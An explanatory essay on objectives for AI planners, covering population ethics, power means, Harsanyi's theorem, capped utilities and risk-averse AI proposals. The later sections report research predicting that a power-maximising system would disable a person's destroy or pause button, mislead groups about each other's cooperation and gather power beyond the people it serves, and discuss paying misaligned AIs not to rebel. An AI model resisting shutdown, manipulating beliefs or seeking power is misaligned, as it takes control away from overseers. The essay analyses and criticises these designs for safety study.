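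Doing nothing is also a choice. A donated liver stays usable for only hours, so if a system can't decide between two patients and waits, neither will get it. If a planner sets no fishing quota, the law determines whether the fishery stays closed or everyone can fish. Eckersley accepts that a system using probabilities will sometimes violate its conditions, at least by inaction. Asking a person avoids this only if someone answers in time, and people can endorse the same cycle that made the score unworkable.

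A series of steps can also do harm even if no single step makes things worse. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, quotes Parfit's example that being a writer might be no better than being a doctor, and being a doctor no better than being a slightly less successful writer, yet the more successful writing career is better than the less successful one.

The same can happen with populations. Suppose a system may make any change that doesn't lead to a worse outcome, and it cannot compare a trillion people at welfare level 3 with 10 billion people at 80 or at 70. It could move from 10 billion people at 80 to the trillion at 3, and then to 10 billion at 70. The rule allows both changes, but the final population is plainly worse than the first.

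A system could avoid that by keeping a record of every option it has given up and refusing anything worse. Eckersley mentions such record keeping for systems whose objectives are still changing as they learn. But the record would block only the second change. The system could still exchange 10 billion excellent lives for a trillion poor ones, because the partial order does not rank that as worse. To block the first change too, designers would need a stricter rule, such as forbidding any change to the population that isn't clearly an improvement. That rule limits risk more than the partial order alone, but it also favours the existing situation, perhaps without justification.

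Designers also have to decide which comparisons the system should leave undecided. Late in his life, Parfit hoped that imprecise comparisons would block the steps leading to the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius replies that imprecision can spread to too many comparisons. It may be unclear whether a small loss for one very well-off person outweighs a similar gain for one badly-off person, but the answer should become clear once enough badly-off people gain. A system that never reached an answer would be useless for much of ordinary policy.

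This favours leaving comparisons between populations of different sizes open, as in the example where world 1 is incomparable with the other three. However, Arrhenius finds it more plausible that imprecision comes from conflicts between values than from differences in size, and such conflicts can also arise in a fixed population.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and designers who do the same could keep maximising the sum. Zuber and colleagues, a group of 29, mostly economists and philosophers, agreed on the weaker claim that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion itself, and they disagree about the reasons for their shared position.

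One reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion is that intuition may be unreliable here. People have little feeling for the size of a trillion and may not see how much a large number of small benefits adds up to. They may also imagine themselves among the ten billion, or picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Another reason is that the impossibility theorems can serve as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, since avoiding it means giving up something else. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) states that every possible approach has at least one implication that seems counterintuitive. In a 2017 paper, Parfit called some of his earlier reasoning a mistake, on the grounds that an implausible conclusion is not enough to refute a strong argument.

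Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't avoid all the theorems. Arrhenius's 2011 version requires only that adding some group of excellent lives be at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. This requirement is weaker than avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, but it still conflicts with four other conditions. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and repaired it by slightly weakening the result. People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion can reject this requirement too, but they then have to let enough barely good lives make up for any amount of suffering.

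Some of the group also argue that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice, since nobody may ever be able to create the enormous population it requires. This argument is reasonable for most human policymaking, but it is less reassuring for an optimiser that can influence population, because the fishery planner preferred a smaller version of the crowded world as soon as it could open new villages. The joint statement is about which ethical theories deserve consideration, and such a theory may still be unsafe for a machine to maximise.

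### Fixing the population that counts

Designers can also decide in advance whose welfare counts. John Q (2023) argues in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* that utilitarianism is a political philosophy about how to distribute resources within a community. He treats utility as a theoretical construct for comparing allocations rather than a number in people's heads that someone could measure and add up. On this view, creating new people to raise a total misuses the idea.

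If the fishery's planner counts only the 1,000 households living there today, a season's total again cannot exceed 1,000, and opening new villages adds nothing to it. But the planner also has no incentive to provide for anyone who moves in, so it could bring in workers to raise the catch and leave them with nothing.

The same problem applies to future people, because the planner would give no weight to a collapse that came after all the present residents had died. Eckersley raises a related concern that AI systems that learn their objectives by pooling existing people's preferences could lead to what he calls "dictatorship of the present".

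The designers could count only people who will exist whatever the planner does. That works for people already born, but policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost everyone's existence would depend on which policy was chosen.

A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Such a view does not necessarily rule out the Repugnant Conclusion either. Zuber and colleagues consider a larger and a smaller population made up of different people. If a life barely worth living is the best one available to each member of the larger population, none of them would be better off if the smaller population existed instead. The view may then give no reason to prefer the smaller population, however good its members' lives would be.

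## Aggregates that give more weight to the worst off

Fixing the population stops a planner from raising its total by adding or removing people, but the planner can still take from a few residents to give slightly more to everyone else. Designers can discourage this by transforming each person's score before adding the scores together, so that a unit gained by someone with little counts for more than a unit gained by someone with a lot. The best-known rules of this kind belong to the family of power means.

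### Power means

For N people with positive scores u1 to uN, the power mean with exponent q is

W = ((u1^q + u2^q + ... + uN^q) / N)^(1/q).

With q = 1 this is the ordinary average. Low scores matter more as q falls. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product of all the scores. Economists call that product Nash welfare, and for a fixed population it gives the same ranking of outcomes as the geometric mean. As q falls without limit, W approaches the lowest score.

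The value of a small gain is proportional to the recipient's current score raised to the power q − 1. Under the average, a small gain counts the same for everyone. Under Nash welfare, it counts nine times as much for a household with a score of 1 as for a household with a score of 9, and with q = −1 it counts 81 times as much.

Suppose a village of four households can choose between three fishing plans:

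| Plan | Household scores | Average | Nash welfare (as a geometric mean) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 9 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 1 |
| B | 4, 4, 9, 9 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

Plan A scores highest on the average, plan B on Nash welfare and plan C on the minimum. Plans A and B both score 6.25 at q = 0.5. As q falls further, plan B leads until plan C overtakes it somewhere between q = −2, where plan B scores 5.17, and q = −3, where it scores 4.90. Designers who choose q are therefore choosing how much the better-off households should give up.

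Maximising the minimum can require very large sacrifices. The minimum ranks 5 units for everyone above 4 units for one household and 9 units for a million others. It is also unaffected by inequality above the bottom. A transfer from a household with 9 units to one with 6 doesn't change the minimum if a third household has 4, so the minimum, like the sum, fails the stronger Pigou–Dalton principle. Every power mean with a finite exponent below 1 satisfies it.

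Giving more weight to the worst off protects people from being singled out, but not from a risk that everyone shares. In the invented fishery of 1,000 households, every household receives the same catch and suffers the same collapse. Every power mean therefore equals that common catch, and the planner still fishes intensively whichever of these aggregates it uses.

### What the scores have to mean

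A power mean also needs scores with a meaningful zero. If someone adds 10 to every household's score in the table, plan A still has the highest average and plan C still has the highest minimum, but the plan with the highest Nash welfare changes from B to A. The product of the scores is now 75,449 for plan A and 70,756 for plan B. The households' lives are the same, but 11 is proportionally much closer to 19 than 1 is to 9.

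Berdoz and Wattenhofer set out which power means are legitimate for different kinds of score, drawing on older results in welfare economics:

| What the scores allow | Permitted aggregates |
|---|---|
| No comparison between people | None |
| Comparing the size of gains and losses, but not who is better off | Sum or average |
| Comparing who is better off, but not by how much | Minimum or maximum |
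| Comparing both, with an arbitrary zero | Average, minimum or maximum |
| Comparing both, with a true zero | Any power mean |

The first row is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which assumes, among other things, that the aggregate follows unanimous preferences and that no single person's preferences always decide the result.

Fish catches and years of life have a true zero, though neither is the same as welfare. A rating from 1 to 5 has no true zero, so if a developer chose the reply with the highest geometric mean rating, relabelling the scale to run from 0.1 to 4.1 could change which reply wins.

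### The cost of finding the worst off

Aggregates that depend on the worst off are also harder to estimate. Suppose a planner wants to know the average welfare of a million people whose scores lie between 0.01 and 1. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove limits on how often a random sample will give a misleading estimate, whatever the distribution of scores. The figures below, calculated from those limits, show how many people the planner must ask to be 99 per cent sure that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true average.

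| Aggregate | People to ask, out of a million |
|---|---|
| Average | About 1,000 |
| Nash welfare (as a geometric mean) | About 24,000 |
| Power mean with q = −1 | About 976,000 |
| Minimum | 990,000 |

Estimating the minimum takes such a large sample because only one person may have the lowest score. A sample of n people out of N misses any particular person with probability 1 − n/N, which is 99.9 per cent for a sample of 1,000 from a million. Even if 1,000 people share the lowest score, a sample of that size misses all of them about 37 per cent of the time. Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave the minimum and maximum out of their guarantees for this reason.

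These are worst-case figures. If nobody's score is close to zero, a much smaller sample is enough for Nash welfare or an aggregate with a negative exponent. But a planner that already had this information would need such an aggregate less.

Independent errors in individual scores mostly cancel in an average, but a planner that goes by the minimum responds to the largest downward error. Suppose 1,000 households all have 0.5 units, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest reading will be about 0.18 on average, and the planner will divert fish to a household that is no hungrier than its neighbours. The planner can find real hardship more reliably by looking where it is likely, such as among households that have stopped landing fish, but it can then miss hardship of a kind nobody expected.

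### Simulated tax planners

Researchers have trained AI planners on aggregates other than the plain sum, notably in simulated tax systems. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small world in which four or ten software agents gather materials, trade and build houses. The agents differ in skill, so some earn more than others for the same work. A planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulator shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner and the agents all use reinforcement learning, and some agents learn to arrange their income to pay less tax.

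The planner maximised one of two objectives: equality multiplied by productivity, or an average of the agents' utilities that gave lower earners more weight. Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of income and from how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a world with four agents, the learned taxes scored 12 per cent higher than the Saez taxes on the first objective and 8 per cent higher on the second. In a simpler economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner's taxes were nearly the same as the formula's.

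The project's first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16 per cent advantage over Saez on equality multiplied by productivity. Compared with an untaxed market, equality was 47 per cent higher and productivity 11 per cent lower, so their product was about 31 per cent higher.

Multiplying productivity by equality discourages extreme outcomes but doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum. If equality falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while productivity rises from 100 to 210, the product rises from 80 to 84. A planner can also raise the product by making everyone similarly poor, as long as productivity doesn't fall too far. Zheng and colleagues warn that their conclusions are not meant for any real economy.

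In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models in place of the trained networks to simulate 100 workers. Each worker had an age, occupation and outlook, and was played by a small Llama model. One, for instance, was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers' skills matched the distribution of incomes in US census data. Another language model acted as planner and adjusted seven tax brackets, using a record of which earlier taxes had worked best.

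The planner reached 90 per cent of the best attainable score when each tax year lasted 128 steps, long enough for the workers to finish adjusting to the new rates, but only 62 per cent when it lasted 8 steps. In a comparison of prompts, removing the advice to settle on a successful tax schedule cut the result from 84.9 to 63 per cent. Karten and colleagues claim an improvement over the Saez taxes in their abstract, but only similar welfare in their introduction.

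Their objective divides each worker's utility by the worker's pre-tax income and adds up the results. This favours low earners, but unlike a power mean, the total can rise when workers become worse off. Suppose a tax makes someone work less, so that their pre-tax income falls from 100 to 50 and their utility from 10 to 8. Their contribution to the objective rises from 0.10 to 0.16. If the same thing happened to everyone, the objective would rise even though every worker had lost utility. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the simulation, so there is no sign that the planner exploited this flaw, but a stronger optimiser might.

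### Scoring power in place of welfare

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) scores each person's power instead of their welfare, where power means the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The AI system needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had a given goal, but it doesn't try to learn which goals they actually have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of the objective from explicit axioms.

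The calculation starts with one person. For each possible goal, the system estimates the probability that the person would attain it, discounted for any delay. It raises each discounted probability to an exponent above 1, for which Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, and adds up the results. The person's power, I, is the base-2 logarithm of that sum, measured in bits.

Someone who can reliably attain any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power, someone with two such options has 1 bit, and someone with no choice has 0. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals that a person can attain reliably. For example, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can attain each of four goals with probability one half. The squares add up to 1, so this person has 0 bits.

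For a population, the aggregate is

P = −log2(2^(−ξI1) + 2^(−ξI2) + ... + 2^(−ξIN)).

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly P penalises inequality. Suppose ξ is 1 and there are two people. If each has 1 bit, the terms are 0.5 and 0.5, and P is 0. If one has 3 bits and the other has none, the terms are 0.125 and 1, and P is −0.17. The second arrangement has a higher total, 3 bits rather than 2, but a lower P.

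For a fixed population, P ranks outcomes in the same order as a power mean, with q = −ξ, of each person's effective number of attainable goals, 2^I. Nobody can become a utility monster under P, because the term for an extremely powerful person is already close to zero and further gains hardly change it.

### The axioms behind the formula

Several of Heitzig and Potham's axioms are standard in welfare economics. P must depend only on the amounts of power people have, not on who has which amount, and it must rise whenever anyone's power rises. People whose power is the same in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. An aggregate that meets these conditions transforms each person's power, adds up the results and may then transform the sum.

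Two less familiar axioms narrow the choice:

- Adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave P unchanged.
- Multiplying everyone's chances of attaining every goal by the same factor, as a common delay would, must not change how P ranks situations.

The axiom about delay leaves three possible transformations: the number of bits itself, an exponential that grows with the number of bits, and −2^(−ξI). Heitzig and Potham select the last by adding either of two further axioms. One is the stronger Pigou–Dalton principle, applied to power instead of welfare. The other requires that some losses to one person be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. A final axiom, about adding up one person's power over two unrelated situations, determines that the outer function is a logarithm.

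The axiom about an all-powerful person excludes the other two transformations, because under either of them such a person would outweigh everyone else in the total. The choice of transformation therefore depends heavily on whether that axiom is acceptable. Someone who rejects it, along with the two axioms about inequality, can keep the rest and simply add up bits.

The same axiom causes a problem if the population can change, because every additional person contributes a positive term inside the logarithm. P therefore falls whenever someone with finite power joins, however well that person lives. A system that could choose who is counted would have an incentive to count fewer people. To prevent this, designers would have to fix the list of people in advance and keep anyone who dies on it, with their power counted as zero. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics, and of deciding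 who counts as human, when such a system operates on a very large scale.

### Protecting a person's last choice

A corollary in the 2026 paper shows how strongly the formula protects someone with little power. Suppose one person and k others each have 1 bit of power, which is a choice between two options. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to the others is large enough to make up for taking away the first person's choice.

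Before the change, each of the k + 1 people contributes 2^(−ξ) to the sum inside the logarithm, so the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Afterwards, the first person has 0 bits and contributes 2^0 = 1. The others still contribute a positive amount, so the sum is now above 1, and a larger sum means a lower P.

The numbers below are arithmetic from the corollary, and Heitzig and Potham do not recommend the larger values of ξ.

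| ξ | Largest number of others whose gains can never justify the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | About 1 million |
| 33 | About 8.6 billion |

The designers would need a ξ of about 33 to protect one person's last choice against gains to 8 billion others. The 2025 paper uses ξ = 1, which protects it against gains to only one other person. The system could still take away someone's last choice if two other people each went from two options to more than four.

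A moderate ξ protects a person better when others already have many options, because they have less to gain. With ξ = 3, each person's term is 1 divided by the cube of their number of options. If 8 billion people already had about 2,100 reliable options each, even unlimited power for all of them would not justify taking away one person's last choice. The protection is weakest when most people have few options.

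A very high ξ can also badly harm the majority. Suppose one person has no choice at all and 8 billion others have almost unlimited power. The sum inside the logarithm is then just above 1. If everyone had exactly two options, the sum with ξ = 33 would be about 0.93, so P would be higher. The system would therefore take away nearly all the options of 8 billion people if that were the only way to give one person a choice between two. It would also have to find that person, which is as hard as finding the minimum of a population.

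Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone should have some choices that society can't override. But a right normally stops others from taking something away, whereas this formula also requires enormous sacrifices to provide it to those who lack it.

### Power over time and under uncertainty

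The system also has to weigh power now against power later, and certain power against a gamble. With discount factor g, the long-term objective is

L = −log2 E[(2^(−ηP0) + g × 2^(−ηP1) + g² × 2^(−ηP2) + ...)^ρ].

P0 is the aggregate now, P1 is the aggregate one step later, and so on, and E is the expected value. A higher η (eta) makes the system more averse to swings in P over time, and a higher ρ (rho) makes it more averse to uncertainty. With ρ = 1, the system can calculate L step by step, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

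Suppose only one step matters, η and ρ are both 1, and the safe action gives a P of 2. A risky action gives a P of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Its average P is also 2, but its L is only 0.91, so the system chooses the safe action. It would reject any gamble with a 25 per cent or greater chance of a P of 0, however high P might otherwise be. With ρ = 2, this threshold falls to 6.25 per cent.

This objective transforms the aggregate as well as each person's power, so it responds to a disaster that affects everyone equally, which a power mean of each season's catches does not. It still allows a risk of disaster if the chance is small enough and the gain is large enough.

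### What such a system would probably do

Heitzig and Potham prove some of their predictions for very small models and offer others as informal hypotheses. They want the system to use soft maximisation, partly because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power. But some of their proofs, including the one about pausing or destroying the system, assume that it always takes the action with the highest L.

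Some of the system's predicted behaviour is attractive. It would offer people many options, but not an overwhelming number, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. One request for confirmation raises the discounted chance that the person gets the intended action from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second request would lower it slightly because of the delay. The system would also usually divide money equally between two people, unless power grew much faster than money.

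Other predictions are worrying for a design meant to limit risk. In one model, a single person has a button that pauses the system and another that destroys it, and the system can disable either. Under most settings of the model, the system disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working, because a pause deprives the person of its help for a while, whereas destruction does so permanently. It leaves both enabled only when it estimates that the person is very unlikely to press the destroy button.

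The system isn't guaranteed to leave the pause button enabled either. In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. When destruction is more than a remote possibility, the system leaves the button enabled only if it estimates that the person will press it less than about one time in eleven. The higher the system's estimate of its own usefulness, the more reason it has to disable the button.

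The system might also deceive people. It could gain by encouraging people in a group to wrongly expect each other to cooperate, if they would cooperate only because of that mistake and cooperation would help them all attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the system predicts. They also expect that the system could acquire more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand.

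Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether resisting destruction and manipulating beliefs are undesirable, because the system does these things only when they raise measured aggregate human power. That defence relies on the system's model being accurate. A system that greatly overestimated its usefulness would disable the pause button when people had most reason to press it. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training might produce convenient but false models of the world, and they call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach to find failures.

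The experimental evidence is slight. The 2025 paper reports a test in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person, who stood behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. With only one person, P is ξ times that person's power, so the test could not show how the formula trades one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs testing in large, safety-critical settings with real people.

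## Caps on the total and aversion to shared risks

Giving more weight to people who have little doesn't by itself make a planner wary of a disaster that strikes everyone equally. Designers can make it wary by transforming the total after adding up the scores. The planner then maximises the expected value of

g(u1 + u2 + ... + uN),

where g rises more slowly as the total grows. The square root is a mild example. A cap is a drastic one, since g then equals the total up to some limit and stays there however much larger the total becomes.

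### Bending the total or bending each score

If the planner knows exactly what each plan will bring, taking the square root of the total doesn't change which plan ranks first. The fishing plan that gives 900 households 0.6 units each and the other 100 nothing still beats the plan that gives all 1,000 households 0.5 units each, since the square roots of the totals are 23.2 and 22.4. If the designers instead take the square root of each household's catch before adding, the equal plan wins by 707 to 697.

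When outcomes are uncertain, applying a concave function to the total can change which option the planner chooses. In the invented fishery, the planner that maximised the plain total fished intensively. If it first takes the square root of each season's total, cautious fishing scores 224 and intensive fishing 166, because doubling a season's catch then raises that season's score by only 41 per cent.

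### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument against bending the total is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has four premises:

- A fixed group of people face prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with probabilities that everyone accepts.
- Each person ranks prospects by expected utility. This means that the person can compare any two prospects, that the comparisons are transitive, that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and that mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which is better.
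- The planner's own ranking of prospects meets the same conditions.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner. This is a version of the Pareto principle.

It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. If the planner must also prefer any prospect that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive. To make them equal, we must also assume that the planner can compare different people's utilities on one scale and treats everyone alike.

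By the Pareto premise, the planner's valuation of a prospect depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two, and so is the planner's valuation. The valuation must therefore be linear in people's expected utilities, which makes it a weighted sum of them.

The theorem's utilities are numbers constructed from people's choices between gambles, and Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these need not measure how well anyone's life goes. The theorem also doesn't support adding up other quantities, such as fish or ratings. But it does create a problem for any planner that applies a nonlinear function to a total of utilities.

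### One coin or a thousand

Suppose each of 1,000 people can have 1 unit of utility for certain, or an even chance of 2.2 units or nothing. The gamble gives 1.1 units on average, so all 1,000 prefer it. The planner maximises the expected square root of the total.

If everyone takes the certain unit, the total is 1,000 and its square root is 31.6. If one coin flip determines everyone's outcome, the total is either 2,200 or 0, and the expected square root is half of 46.9, or 23.5. The planner therefore refuses the gamble, although everyone wants it.

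If each person has a separate coin, about half of them win. The total is almost certain to be close to 1,100, so the expected square root is 33.2 and the planner accepts. Each person faces the same odds with one shared coin as with a thousand separate ones, so everyone is indifferent. The planner prefers separate coins, which violates Harsanyi's Pareto premise.

Someone worried about collapse might want this, since the planner resists a risk only to the extent that people share it. But to resist a shared risk, the planner has to overrule a unanimous preference.

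### Diamond and Fleurbaey

Two economists who rejected parts of Harsanyi's argument are natural allies for such a planner. Neither turns out to be much help to it.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the planner must rank prospects by expected utility. Suppose two equally needy patients are waiting for one liver. A planner that maximises the sum is indifferent between giving it to the first patient and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss better, because it gives the second patient a fair chance. A planner could reflect this by applying a concave function to each person's expected score and adding the results. But in the earlier coin example, everyone's expected score rises from 1 to 1.1 however many coins are tossed, so this planner accepts the gamble in both cases.

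In a 2010 paper on risky social situations, Marc Fleurbaey questioned the Pareto premise instead. With a thousand separate coins, the planner knows that about 500 people will end up with nothing. Each person accepts the gamble only because nobody knows who will lose, and the losers would object if they knew. Fleurbaey therefore evaluates each possible final distribution, taking its inequality into account, and then averages over the possibilities. The expected power mean is one such rule.

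With a single coin, however, everyone wins or everyone loses, so there is no hidden group of losers to protect. Fleurbaey would respect people's preferences in this case but can overrule them about separate coins, whereas the planner with the square root does the opposite.

| What the planner maximises | 1 unit for certain | One coin for all | Separate coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
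| Expected square root of the total | 31.6 | 23.5 | 33.2 |
| Sum of the square roots of expected scores (after Diamond) | 1,000 | 1,049 | 1,049 |
| Expected power mean with q = 0.5 (after Fleurbaey) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Expected sum of the square roots of scores | 1,000 | 742 | 742 |

The planner refuses the shared coin and accepts the separate ones only when it uses the square root of the total. Designers who want this behaviour need a reason to object to shared losses in particular. One possible reason is that if everyone loses at once, nobody is left to help society recover. But if the scores already include the harm of being beyond help, taking the square root of the total counts that harm twice.

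### When everyone relies on the same forecast

The case for overruling people is stronger when their agreement rests on a single source. Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities as given, but real people get them from somewhere. If 1,000 people had each investigated the gamble, their agreement would be strong evidence that it was a good one. If they had all read the same forecast, perhaps from the same AI model, their agreement would add little evidence beyond the forecast itself.

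A fault in the forecast also turns separate risks into a shared one. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the forecast is worthless and everyone's coin comes up badly. The expected total from the separate coins is then 1,045, still more than the 1,000 from refusing the gamble. But the expected square root of the total is 31.5, just below the 31.6 from refusing, so a planner that maximises the expected square root refuses.

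If that planner's own model is faulty and it assigns no probability to the fault, it scores the separate coins at 33.2 and accepts. If the doubt is as high as 10 per cent, the expected total falls to 990, so a planner that maximises the plain total would refuse as well. Applying a concave function to the total therefore changes the decision only over a range of moderate doubts. In that range, the planner could also tell people about its doubt and ask them again. If they still wanted the gamble, the shared forecast would no longer be a reason to overrule them.

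### A paradox about tiny probabilities

Taking the square root of the total makes a planner more cautious, but it doesn't limit what the planner will risk for a large enough prize. A planner that maximises the expected total will give up a guaranteed total for a one-in-a-million chance of a larger one if the larger one is more than a million times as large. With the square root, it must be more than a trillion times as large. Only a function with an upper limit rules out such gambles entirely.

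*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that an upper limit has its own drawback. In the paper's story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1 per cent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living past that night.

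Any theory that evaluates such prospects must have at least one of three properties:

- A reckless theory holds that for any certain good, however great, and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize at that probability would be better.
- A timid theory holds that there are cases where a slight fall in the probability of a prize outweighs any increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight".
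- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's offers. If a theory isn't timid, there is always a larger prize that makes up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of such steps can bring the probability as close to zero as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

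A planner that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it does. The total has no limit if the planner can keep creating people, as in the Repugnant Conclusion. Beckstead and Thomas point to arguments that lead from the Pareto principle and equal treatment of persons to a utility function with no limit, so the principles that favour adding up scores across people also favour recklessness. If the population is fixed and each person's score has a maximum, the total is already limited, and a series of gambles with ever larger prizes soon has to end.

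Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. If the rule is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, the answer depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years can also be described as a very small chance of each of many slightly different decades, and a planner that ignored all of these would give the prospect no value. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a prospect, except to break ties, but they find the result especially timid. It would also be a poor safety rule, because a planner that ignored the worst 1 per cent of outcomes would ignore a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying a fishery.

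*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) recommends setting the formal theory aside when values are huge, as people did for most of history. A person can do that when an argument starts to look absurd, but a designer who wants software to do it has to specify when it should stop calculating and what it should do instead.

### What a cap costs near its limit

Suppose a planner values a total U at 1 − e^(−0.01U), which rises quickly and then levels off towards 1. At a total of 1,000, the value is within 0.005 per cent of that limit. The planner would therefore refuse to take an extra one-in-10,000 risk of losing everything, however large the possible gain. If the total were 2,000, the planner would accept a certain loss of half of it to remove the same risk.

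The limit also has to suit the size of the population. With this function, the planner accepts the shared coin for 10 people and refuses it for 20. For 1,000 people, it values the coin at most as much as a guaranteed total of 69 units, or about 0.07 each, although every one of them would choose the gamble over a guaranteed 1 unit. If each person has a separate coin, the planner accepts the gambles for any number of people.

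A hard cap makes a planner indifferent to large losses as well as large gains. If the cap is 1,000 and the total is 1,500, the planner's score stays the same when the total falls by 500, even if that leaves hundreds of households with no fish. A lower limit on value has a similar effect when things are going badly, because further suffering hardly changes the score. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful about lower limits, since extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad.

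They also describe a case in which timidity looks wrong even for an unlikely prize. A raffle has a 10 per cent chance of drawing a golden ticket, which saves 1,000 lives. In an improved raffle, the ticket saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1 per cent chance that the mechanism fails and only 999 are saved. The improved raffle seems much better. In the next version, the ticket saves 100,000, or 998 if the mechanism fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and saves none if the mechanism fails. A planner that prefers the original raffle to this one must have rejected one of the steps, refusing to save ten times as many lives if the mechanism works because of a small chance of saving one fewer.

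Another problem is that the value of helping people depends on how well others are doing elsewhere. If the cap applies to the whole world's welfare, gains in distant countries bring the total closer to the limit and make local gains worth less. Beckstead and Thomas argue that wonderful events long ago in remote galaxies could not make it unimportant to greatly improve the lives of people in extreme poverty.

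Caps can still be useful despite these drawbacks. A planner that refuses some excellent gambles may be preferable to one that will risk everything on a long shot, particularly if people can approve exceptions. But the designers have to keep the total well below the limit, or the planner will have little incentive to help the people it is supposed to help.

### AIs that are cautious about their own money

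In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill apply the same curve to an AI's preferences about resources it controls, such as money and computing power, rather than to the welfare of a population. They argue that developers should train AIs to be risk-averse about these resources so that paying an AI with the wrong goals not to rebel becomes affordable.

Suppose such an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it enormous resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Now suppose it values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). Successful rebellion is then worth almost exactly 1, so rebelling has an expected value of 0.5. If the AI thinks people will keep a promise to pay x dollars with a probability of only 51 per cent,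 it cooperates when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying many times more to allow for error. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would want about $3.94 million.

This function has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, meaning that the AI's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer. CARA also makes it easy to reward correct choices, because trainers don't need to know how much money the AI thinks it already has. But an AI can be too risk-averse. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

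Developers could describe the AI as risk-averse in the documents that define its character, or train it on hypothetical choices. A more unusual proposal is to offer it real lotteries, such as a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, reward the choice that fits the curve, and let it spend the winnings.

Another method adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning. Trainers set each payment so that the AI's utility from money is proportional to its reward. If a full reward corresponds to a utility of 0.9, for example, half the reward earns about $60 and the full reward about $230. An AI that learns to maximise expected reward will therefore act as if extra dollars were worth less and less to it. The AI learns nothing about risk from this method if it can only succeed or fail, because raising the chance of success is then the best choice under every attitude to risk.

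### Does the caution carry over?

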